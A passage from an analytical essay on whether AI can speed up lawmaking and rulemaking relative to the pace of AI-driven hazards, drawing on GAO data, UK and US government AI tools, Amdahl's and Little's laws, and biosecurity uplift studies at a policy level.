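The midpoints add up to nearly eight years, which is close to the actual average. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA's standards had taken more than seven years on average and as long as 19, according to Safety+Health's *Road to rulemaking*.

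OSHA's three long stages of deciding and developing contain most of the analysis, including risk assessments, feasibility studies and drafting. But they also contain meetings with employers and unions, consultations with advisory committees and a special review for small businesses. Because the stages don't separate analysis from this other work, the next table uses two guesses about how much of those 75 months is analysis.

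| Process | Total months | Months of analysis | Total speed-up at s = 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative law | 48 | 15 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| OSHA rule, if half of the three long stages is analysis | 95 | 37.5 | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| OSHA rule, if all of it is analysis | 95 | 75 | 3.45 | 4.75 |

Nobody seems to know which guess is closer. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) reports that none of the four departments and agencies GAO asked routinely tracked the staff hours they spent on rules. An official at the Department of Transportation said that knowing where the time went was critically important for redesigning the process. The 16 rules GAO sampled took just over four years on average, roughly 2.6 years before the agency published a proposal and 1.6 after. If all the time before the proposal were spent on analysis, making analysis ten times faster would make the whole process about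 2.3 times faster. The actual gain would be smaller, because staff sometimes set a rule aside for months when their managers found something more urgent.

Published figures on European Union lawmaking mostly cover bargaining, because the European Commission does much of its analysis before it proposes a law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then have to agree on a text. Between 2019 and 2024, agreement took 17 months on average at first reading and 39 months when a second was needed (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). They settled 86% of proposals at first reading, and *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) counts 973 trilogues, or meetings where negotiators from the three institutions look for a compromise, in those five years. An AI that wrote the Commission's proposal overnight would barely shorten the 17 months.

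The second reading itself may not cause the extra 22 months, since the laws that reach it are probably the most disputed. In the United States, economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average, but over four years when the agency had first invited comments on a rough plan, according to a Public Citizen study described in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Here too, the early round of comments may cause the delay, or agencies may hold one only when they expect trouble.

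### Sorting the public's replies

Governments have published more figures on AI for handling consultation replies than for any other step of making a law. The British government built a tool called Consult, which uses a language model to find the themes in free-text replies and label each reply with them. In 2025, officials used it on more than 50,000 replies to the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the water industry. Sorting them took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports the government's claim that sorting by hand would have taken weeks.

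The government also reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Those percentages aren't comparable, because it is easier to match either of two groups than to match a particular one. The F1 score gives a fairer comparison. It combines the share of the right themes that a sorter finds with the share of its chosen themes that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, modestly higher than the 0.74 the groups scored against each other.

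It is less clear how closely the experts checked. The UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that in an earlier Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, which drew around 2,000 replies, reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds on each reply and left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of them. At that pace, one reviewer would need about 320 hours for 50,000 replies. The reported 22 hours allow 1.6 seconds per reply, so the experts must have checked a sample, unless a large team spent 22 hours each. The commission's team did read the replies from industry bodies and other stakeholders in detail. The remaining replies probably each received less human reading, much as happened in code review.

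Consult shortened one step of analysis. The government says Consult also sped up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, but gives no dates to show by how much. Abolishing a regulator still takes an act of Parliament. If the "weeks" of sorting amounted to two months, removing them would shorten the 48-month law by 4%. The government mainly hopes to save 75,000 days of staff work a year, which would lower costs and raise throughput even if no single law were made sooner.

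### Writing the text

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should get from an idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. At a demonstration, the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced there looked like a proposed rule but appeared to lack the text of the rule itself.

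GAO's 2009 sample allows a rough estimate of the 30-day target's effect. Four of the 16 rules came from the Department of Transportation. On average, they took 18 months to be published as proposals and about 21.5 more to become final. If the department met its target and White House review took the full 90 days allowed, the first 18 months would shrink to about four. The total would fall from 39.5 months to 25.5, making the process about 1.5 times as fast.

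It is unknown whether the total time to make a rule has fallen. By January the department had drafted one aviation rule with AI but had not yet published it. By July its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, was saying that AI sped up rulemaking by processing the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports his before-and-after figure for software projects but none for rules. The department also has to wait for people to write the comments. When its road safety agency proposed new brake standards for driverless cars on 26 June 2026, it gave the public until 27 July to comment, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

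Drafting with AI can even take longer. Members of Congress increasingly use ChatGPT and Claude to write bills, and the drafts often contain incorrect citations of existing law or poorly defined terms. House lawyers sometimes need more time to repair such a bill than to write one from scratch, according to Astera's *Politico сообщило об ошибках в подготовленных с помощью ИИ законопроектах в США*, a Russian summary of reporting by Politico. For those bills, the speed-up factor for drafting is below 1. The account is second-hand and contains no estimate of how common the problem is.

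A mistake that survives into a final rule causes a much longer delay. American courts can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning was inadequate, and former federal officials expect AI to make this more likely, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a related concern that agencies will find AI-assisted decisions harder to explain and defend. Suppose a court blocks one of the department's faster rules, strikes it down after two years, and the department starts again. The department loses those two years plus another 25.5 months, a total of 49.5 months. AI saved 14 months, so if it raised the chance of such a defeat by more than 28 percentage points, rules would on average arrive later than before.

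In April 2025 the government of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI would "accelerate the issuance of legislation by up to 70%", according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. The trade magazine Telecom Review describes this as a cut in the time for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. A 70% cut would make lawmaking 3.3 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes the steps it shortens ten times as fast, those steps must take at least 78% of the time now, leaving at most 22% for bargaining and fixed waits.

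The Emirates may come closer to that share than most countries, because the cabinet and the ruling families decide on laws and the Federal National Council only advises. The 70% was still a target in November 2026, when the system was under development. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, hoped to offer it to government bodies and lawyers in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). It is supposed to spot gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. The target may matter less than the headlines suggested, since a government white paper on the system ranks coherent and clear legislation above "faster law", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

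### Skipping a wait

Governments can already shorten the fixed steps. US agencies normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments, but they can skip this when they have "good cause", according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Legis1 reports that agencies expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, citing good cause for 41. Even outside the pandemic, they issued two to ten major rules a year without a proposal from 2013 to early 2025.

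An agency that skips the proposal saves the month for comments and the time it would spend sorting them, answering them and revising the text. But it loses the information in those comments, and haste may also affect its analysis. Agencies reported the economic effects of only 66% of the expedited rules that GAO reviewed. AI could help by producing a cost estimate in the few days that an emergency allows.

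### Finding common ground

The best-known attempt to use AI to help people reach agreement is an experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2024. They trained a language model at Google DeepMind to act as a mediator and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain each wrote down their opinions on a political question. The model drafted several statements the whole group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one with the most predicted support. Members then criticised that statement, and the model revised it.

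More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided after the discussion. The successful statements took minority objections into account instead of just restating the majority view. Tessler and colleagues got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

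So AI can do the mediator's writing, and people will move a little towards each other in response. But the experiment didn't produce a law, so it couldn't show whether AI shortens the total time needed to make one. The participants also had much less at stake than legislators do, since they had no party to answer to or seat to lose, and nobody was going to enforce the statement they agreed on. A negotiator in a trilogue often knows what a fair compromise would look like but holds out because her government wants better terms.

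### One major issue at a time

Even legislators who are ready to compromise may have to wait their turn. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain why in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), starting from Herbert Simon's observation that a person can concentrate on only one thing at a time. Organisations get round this limit by dividing up the work, as a legislature does with committees. One committee can hear evidence on a fisheries bill while another studies a pensions bill, so both bills move forward in parallel.

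Committees can work on separate bills in parallel as long as specialists can settle a matter among themselves and their colleagues accept their decisions. Once an issue divides the parties or alarms the public, it goes to the party leaders, the full chamber and often the head of government, who handle such issues more or less in sequence. In Amdahl's terms, committee work is the parallel part of lawmaking, and work that needs the leaders' attention is the serial part. If AI helps every committee finish its reports sooner, more bills will reach the same few leaders.

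In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues analyse 1,419 bills about AI in American state legislatures from 2017 to 2026. The number of bills per year grew more than 35-fold, but most never reached a vote of the full chamber. Whether a bill went to a specialist committee mattered most for reaching that vote, and support from both parties mattered most for becoming law. The study covers whether bills pass, not how long they take, but the growth in bills shows that these legislatures have no shortage of drafts.

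Rules also wait in queues at agencies. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* examined 76 significant rules that the Federal Aviation Administration worked on between 1995 and 2000. For a quarter of the rules that Congress had ordered, the agency took at least five years to start work. Once started, a rule took a median of two and a half years. If the rules waited because staff were busy, AI could have helped more by freeing staff than by speeding up any stage, but faster drafting would not have helped if they waited because no senior official cared about them.

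Jones and Baumgartner also found that policy moves in bursts. In the American federal budget, most programmes change very little from year to year, and a few change enormously. Legislators can neglect an issue for decades, then pass a law on it within weeks when something forces it to the top of the agenda. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 21 months of bargaining in the illustrative law could therefore shrink to one month after a disaster, but may grow far longer for a hazard that has not yet hurt anybody.

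### What hurry costs

Some writers think a legislature should be slow. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Social Acceleration* that democracies need time for people to form opinions, organise and hear each other out. This takes longer as a society becomes more varied and its members share fewer assumptions. Meanwhile, technology and markets move faster and leave less time for it. Rosa calls the result desynchronisation. He expects decisions to shift from parliaments to bodies that can decide quickly, such as courts, companies and governments.

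William Scheuerman, a political theorist, makes a similar point about constitutions in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). The classic defenders of the separation of powers expected each branch to work at its own pace. A legislature would make general rules for the future after long debate, and an executive would act at once when it had to. When everything speeds up, the executive gains power at the legislature's expense. The uses of AI so far fit his worry. Consult belongs to a government, Gemini drafts rules for a government department, and the Emirati system comes from a cabinet office. The US House is the legislature in this group, and its lawyers are correcting drafts written by others.

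Delay can also improve a law. Enow argues in *The 30-Day problem* that slow democratic procedures often reveal risks that a rushed process misses, and cites the EU's long deliberations over its AI Act. The timeline supports this. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the act that took effect in August 2024 has a chapter on such models. Had the EU finished in a year, the act would have left out this important class of models.

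But this was partly luck, and a quick first law followed by a quick amendment in 2023 might have been even better. That would require legislators to be willing to reopen an issue they had just dealt with, and if Jones and Baumgartner are right, legislators usually move on to something else.

Rosa and Scheuerman defend the time that people spend arguing and changing their minds, but they give no reason to leave an aviation rule waiting five years before anyone starts work on it. In principle, a government could remove idle time without shortening debate. Few governments could currently tell the two apart, since GAO found that agencies could not say where their time went. Officials could also use the time AI saves to deliberate better, as Gustafson's users used faster computers to run finer grids. The British government says Consult "freed up time to focus on the implications". Total time would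 then stay the same, but the law would be better.

### Could AI do the bargaining?

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that AI advisers might find bargains people had missed. AI might also negotiate directly. Each party could tell an AI negotiator what it wants and what it would give up, and the negotiators could try thousands of packages overnight. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a software agent that learns the citizen's views and votes on bills accordingly, which might make elected politicians unnecessary.

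In the illustrative law, using AI negotiators would save more time than any improvement in analysis. If they cut the 21 months of bargaining to two, and analysis ran ten times faster, the law would take 15.5 months, making the process 3.1 times faster. Most of the remaining time would be the 12 months of fixed waits, which legislators could vote to shorten. Amdahl's ceiling of 1.45 on the speedup applies only while people do the bargaining themselves.

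AI forecasters could also help. If two parties disagree about whether licensing laboratories would drive research abroad, a forecast may lead them to agree, but only if both trust it. Many disputes, however, are about who should bear a law's burdens rather than how large those burdens will be.

Handing the bargaining to AI raises a harder problem, because a negotiating program works from what its party wants at the start, and people often discover what they want by arguing. In the Habermas Machine experiment, people changed their views because they read and answered the statements themselves. Two programs that settle overnight would not change the views of voters on either side, and the losing side would have no more reason to accept the result than it had the day before. Parties would also have an incentive to exaggerate their demands to the program, as they do with human mediators.

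Somebody would also have to answer for the outcome, and a court may not let officials shift that responsibility to a chatbot. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a 2026 American case in which staff of the Department of Government Efficiency pasted summaries of research and arts grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In court it argued that the chatbot's answers had only provided "context". The judge disagreed, because the staff had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers as their reasons. The case concerned grants, not legislation, but the same principle would stop a minister from blaming a bad bargain on an AI negotiator.

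Al Hammadi applied a similar standard to trade licences, a much smaller decision, in a speech reported by Al Bayan. If an AI agent issues them, she said, applicants must get fair treatment, know which authority is responsible, and be able to challenge a wrong or biased decision. For a law, this standard would require at least that elected members set the negotiator's instructions in public, can explain the result in their own words, and can reject it. Members would have to read the result to explain it, which would use some of the time saved. If four of the 19 months saved on bargaining were spent on reading and debate, the law would take 19.5 months, still 2.5 times faster than at the start.

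Legislators can also do the slow bargaining in advance. Enow suggests that they set broad limits and let standing expert bodies decide technical matters quickly within those limits, subject to audit. American drug law has worked roughly like this since 1984. When a dangerous new substance appears, the attorney general can ban it temporarily after 30 days' notice, while the slower procedure for a permanent ban continues. Congress bargained over that power once, so it doesn't have to bargain again for each new drug.

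## Does a slow legislature delay the hazard, or only the rules for it?

A slow legislature delays the hazard only if nobody can use the technology until a law passes, and neither Amdahl's law nor Baumol's model determines whether that is the case. In the example of six years of research and four of legislation, faster research still left a total of 4.6 years, down from ten, because parliament had to pass a law before anyone could sell the technology. If nobody has to wait for the law, the hazard in the same example exists for years without a rule.

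### Three ways to connect research and legislation

Suppose again that research takes six years at the old pace and 0.6 years at ten times that pace, while legislation takes four years either way.

Some technologies need approval before people can make or use them. Parliament starts work when the research ends, and the technology and its rule arrive together, after 10 years at the old pace and 4.6 years at the new one, so the hazard–governance gap is zero in both cases. A slow legislature therefore delays both the hazard and any benefits of these technologies.

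If the hazard doesn't depend on a law being passed first, parliament may start work on a rule only after the hazard appears. At the old pace of research, the hazard appears in year 6 and the rule takes effect in year 10. If research runs ten times faster, the dates are 0.6 and 4.6. The gap is still four years, but ten times as much technical change now fits into it. Researchers could complete the original six-year project more than six times in that gap, so the hazard may have become cheaper to produce, or changed into something the draft law doesn't cover.

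Parliament may also start work on the same day as the researchers, because somebody foresaw the hazard. At the old pace of research, the rule arrives in year 4, two years before the hazard. With faster research, the hazard arrives after 0.6 years, and the rule, which still takes four years, is 3.4 years late.

| Arrangement | Gap at the old pace | Gap with research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
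| The technology waits for the law | 0 | 0 |
| Legislation starts when the hazard appears | 4 years | 4 years |
| Both start on the same day | −2 years | 3.4 years |

One formula covers the two arrangements without a gate. If research takes R years at the old pace, legislation takes D years, and parliament starts when a share f of the research is complete, then:

gap = D − (1 − f) × R/s

If parliament waits for the hazard, f is 1 and the gap is D, however fast research goes. If parliament and the research start at the same time, f is 0 and the gap is D − R/s, which turns positive once research runs more than 1.5 times as fast. The first increases in speed raise the gap most. Doubling the speed of research turns parliament's two-year lead into a one-year lag, but no speed-up could make the lag longer than four years.

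The effect of a faster legislature also depends on whether there is a gate. If parliament took two years instead of four, a technology behind a gate would arrive after 2.6 years instead of 4.6. Without a gate, the hazard would arrive on the same date as before, but the rule would arrive two years sooner. A slow parliament therefore delays dangerous technology only if there is a gate.

### What happens when officials do nothing

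A drug company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and a power company may not start a reactor without an operating licence, so inaction by the regulator delays the technology. Someone who discovers a new laboratory method can usually publish it without permission, so the method can become available even if regulators do nothing.

From 1938, American law required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug, but the application took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time, so a slow FDA let drugs through. Congress reversed this default in 1962, and since then a drug has needed the FDA's approval, so a slow FDA holds drugs back. The 1938 law itself came late, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people.

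Restrictions on information have a worse record. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe several in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

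Nuclear weapons have been easier to control because they depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Even so, control has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and occasional military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, because its basic techniques are well known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. A restriction on releasing AI models might therefore hold for a few months, which is short compared with a law that takes four years to pass.

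Regulation can delay one use of a discovery without delaying another. Suppose that research makes both a dangerous virus and a vaccine against it possible after 0.6 years. The vaccine maker waits four years for approval and the attacker doesn't, so people are exposed to the virus for those four years without a vaccine. An agency that kept its normal pace would therefore delay only the defence, though regulators can act much faster in an emergency, as the FDA did with the first COVID-19 vaccine.

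### Does slow growth mean slow hazards?

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, uses the cost disease to argue that slow activities will take up a growing share of the economy as AI improves the others. In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he puts government at about 18% of the American economy, health care at almost 20% and education at 6 or 7%. He guesses that these sectors and non-profit organisations together make up half of it. He doubts that organisations in these sectors will use AI well, and thinks that others would need perhaps 30 years to replace those that don't.

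Patel objected that AI could supply every barber's shop with a thousand times as many workers, so labour would no longer be scarce. Cowen replied that if intelligence suddenly became abundant, each extra unit of it would matter less, while energy, regulation and public acceptance would become scarcer by comparison and matter more. He gave the example of clean water, which is still unreliable in much of sub-Saharan Africa even though there are people clever enough to supply it. He also expects opposition to grow as people see AI changing the world they prepared their children for.

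Cowen's main example is new drugs, which need approval before they can be sold. He argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approval would limit the number of new drugs. He thinks a drug that used to take 20 years might take ten. By Amdahl's formula, if AI makes its share of the work ten times faster, a halved total implies that about nine of the 20 years go on trials, regulation and other steps that AI doesn't speed up. His argument therefore holds for hazards that come with licensed drugs or new reactors.

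His conclusion, though, is about annual economic growth, which he guesses AI will raise by half a percentage point. If growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, the economy will be about 19% larger after 35 years than it would have been. Because growth depends on the whole economy, it can stay slow while a small field changes completely, as the example of gene synthesis showed. A hazard arises as soon as the first person or group is able to create it.

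For example, suppose ten laboratories are each six years away from the same dangerous discovery. Nine are in universities that adopt AI as slowly as Cowen expects, and one adopts it fully and finishes in 0.6 years. The average time to the discovery falls only from six years to 5.5, but the hazard exists 5.4 years sooner.

This holds only for hazards that one laboratory can create. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals, which need factories, electricity, materials and thousands of workers. Cowen's bottlenecks apply to these even without legal restrictions. He notes that new nuclear power stations may take ten years or more to build.

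### Adoption and attackers

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to use those products, and expect each to move at its own pace. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan cites a survey-based estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

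He also argues that the pace of adoption limits the pace of innovation. In his view, AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from real-world use, as self-driving cars did. If so, slow adoption would delay even hazards that need no approval, because it would limit the speed-up factor for research itself. The argument is more convincing for driving than for designing molecules on a computer, where a laboratory can generate and test many candidates without waiting for public adoption.

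Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow economic change does not extend to misuse, though. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital that buys an AI system has to train staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators, but a criminal who uses the same system to break into the hospital's network does not. Kapoor and Narayanan think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

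They warn against legislating too early. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, summarises their position as saying that AI safety laws passed now would have the wrong targets. This complicates the arrangement in which parliament and the researchers start at the same time, because a rule closes the gap only if it addresses the hazard that appears.

At the old pace, parliament lost little by guessing wrong. It finished the law in year 4, saw the real hazard in year 6 and could have a better law by year 10, the same date as if it had waited. If research runs ten times faster, parliament sees the hazard in year 0.6, so starting early brings the law forward only from year 4.6 to year 4. If it guesses wrong and finishes that law before starting again, the right law arrives in year 8, 3.4 years later than if it had waited. Starting early therefore saves time on average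 only if the chance of guessing right is above 85%.

That calculation assumes that parliament ignores the hazard when it appears after seven months. A parliament that revised its bill at that point would lose nothing by having started before the hazard appeared. The European Union did something similar when it added general-purpose models to the AI Act during negotiations. When research is faster, being willing to change a bill halfway therefore matters more than starting early.

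### Breaking one link

Jones thinks the weak links that slow growth may speed up the risks, because an attacker has to break only one of them. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the constant-elasticity formula, with ten equally important links and Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 for σ, making one link ten times better raises total output by less than 5%, while cutting one link to a tenth of its former level lowers total output by 74%. As σ approaches 0, the gain approaches zero and the loss approaches 90%.

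So the same AI could have a small effect on growth and a large effect on how much damage one person can do. In slides from February 2026, Jones adds that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them. He worries that AI might give many more people comparable power, for example by helping someone design a virus that is more lethal than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months.

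However, the formula does not account for repair. When supply chains broke during the pandemic, firms found other suppliers within months or years. A bank can restore its records from a backup. The 74% loss applies to a link that stays broken and has no spare, so redundancy is a defence even where σ is low.

An attack also has essential steps. A hacker needs a flaw in the target's software, and a person who wants to cause an epidemic needs materials, equipment and skill. If σ is low for production, it may be low for attacks too, and a brilliant design would then achieve little without the other steps. Jones's argument is therefore most persuasive for cyberattacks, where software can do nearly every step. For engineered pathogens, the argument's strength depends on how much AI helps with physical work.

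Jones recommends using the years before AI transforms the economy to prepare. He calculates that if people value their lives as highly as American policy usually assumes, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of national income a year on safety. Jones admits that this leaves out how much risk the money would remove. He treats $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of national income, as easy to justify. But if weak links delay the benefits and not the dangers, slow economic growth is a bad indicator of how much time is left to prepare.

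### The hazard's own slow steps

Amdahl's law also applies to the research that leads to a hazard. Suppose three of the six years of research are laboratory work that AI doesn't speed up, and AI does the rest ten times faster. The research then takes 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 years, instead of the 0.6 years it would take if AI sped up all of it. If parliament starts on the same day and takes four years to pass a law, the law arrives 0.7 years after the hazard instead of 3.4.

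If physical work took slightly more than 3.8 of the original six years, or about 63%, the law would again arrive before the hazard. Physical work doesn't help if parliament waits for the hazard to appear, because its four years of legislating begin only then. It can help a parliament that starts early, but how much depends on whether AI also speeds up the laboratory steps.

The largest direct test of this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the laboratory side of producing a virus.

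Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though a reduction was also possible.

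AI seemed to help with the intermediate steps. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 recorded steps, and those who learned to grow cells did so about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and people with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping.

The results were different for work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a later study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological analysis tasks as novices with only the internet. A large improvement in the digital part and a much smaller one in the overall result is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts. But the two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so their figures can't be used to calculate what share of the work is slow.

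### What newer models might change

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The author warns that the trial covers only one kind of threat, a novice who wants to do laboratory work, and may understate how much AI can help people who have had time to learn to use it. Hong and colleagues likewise advise against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to find.

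In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the RAND Corporation published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a second look at the trial's records. They wanted to know whether people had failed because they lacked manual skill or because the AI had misled them, and they concentrated on one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the people with AI as having passed the planning stage. After checking laboratory notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the 56 originally counted.

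In the original group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials. If perfect advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% had again succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Better planning advice alone would have roughly doubled the number of successes, with the remaining people held back by the manual work. This estimate is rough because those who planned badly may also have been clumsier, and better models could help with the manual work too. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

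No such repeat of the 2025 trial appears to have published results yet. Reflection, the AI company that published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), wrote in November that its own laboratory trials of more capable models were at an early stage. The 2025 trial occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Trials are slow partly because people need time to learn laboratory skills. A legislature that waited for a trial's results before starting its four-year process would add the length of the trial to the gap between the hazard and the rules for it. METR's author suggests running trials about twice a year and building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

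There is disagreement about how long manual skill will remain a barrier. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by practising for years beside someone more experienced. On this view, AI can make instructions easier to find but can't yet pass on the skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that lab inexperience is a poor basis for security. The trial provides some support for both views. Very few novices completed the core tasks, but more than half in both groups learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be much harder.

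Automation could eventually remove part of the manual work. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still prepared the lab's materials, restocked it and dealt with some breakdowns, and that the published study doesn't show what a novice could do with it. Still, the lab suggests that manual skill is a slow step that engineers can work to speed up, unlike a statutory waiting period.

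A large improvement in laboratory skill might raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which would still be a large increase in a risk of this kind. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the idea that an attack has several essential steps and that AI would help with only some of them.

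### Gates on physical steps

Attackers don't seek legal approval, but they may have to buy materials from regulated sellers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to screen orders of synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for weaknesses in these defences. Such measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't restrict AI companies.

Their remedy of many small protective measures depends on the legislature whose slowness creates the problem. They acknowledge that it would require passing laws, finding money and coordinating many agencies, all of which they think the American government has become bad at after decades of adding procedures and opportunities to block decisions. A president can restrict an AI company much more quickly, which makes that option tempting even if it works less well.

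The United States has recently acted on one of these measures. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed a report in *Science* on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts had given qualified praise. Such rules control a step in producing the hazard. Someone who designs a sequence in an afternoon instead of a year still has to order the DNA, and the seller checks the order under a rule that already exists. Faster research therefore does not make the rule too late for attackers who depend on such an order.

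## How large does the gap between hazards and rules become?

In the example of six years of research and four of legislation, the gap never exceeds four years, because parliament starts work on a rule no later than the day the hazard appears. But research continues after the first hazard, and Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries that AI far more capable than people could make science create such problems faster. The next hazard may then appear while parliament is still working on a rule for the last one.

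Little's law, a rule about queues, gives the number of hazards that lack a rule at any time:

average number waiting = arrivals per year × average delay in years

If 20 people an hour enter a café and stay for half an hour on average, the café has ten customers on average. Cobham proposed the rule in 1954 and John Little proved it in 1961, according to *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026). It holds even if people arrive at irregular times, as long as the averages are stable.

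Suppose a new hazard appears every two years and parliament takes four years to put a rule in force. Then 0.5 × 4 = 2 hazards lack a rule at any time. If research runs ten times faster, five hazards appear every year and 5 × 4 = 20 lack a rule, though each rule still arrives four years after its hazard. The inputs here and in the examples below are illustrative.

A shorter delay proportionally reduces the number of hazards without a rule. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) gives examples of American AI provisions that took between 435 and 664 days from proposal to enactment. At five hazards a year, such delays would leave six to nine hazards without a rule. But those provisions were modest, such as AI training for procurement staff, and the counts exclude the time before anyone proposed them.

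An average delay can also hide a few very long ones. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) examined 1,672 resolved issues in Apache open-source projects. The backlog rose and fell roughly as Little's law predicts, but the mean time to resolve an issue was 10.7 times the median because some issues stayed open far longer than most. If nine laws took two years each and a tenth took 22, the average would be four years, and the hazard awaiting the tenth law would account for more than half of the total time hazards went without a rule.

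### More hazards than laws

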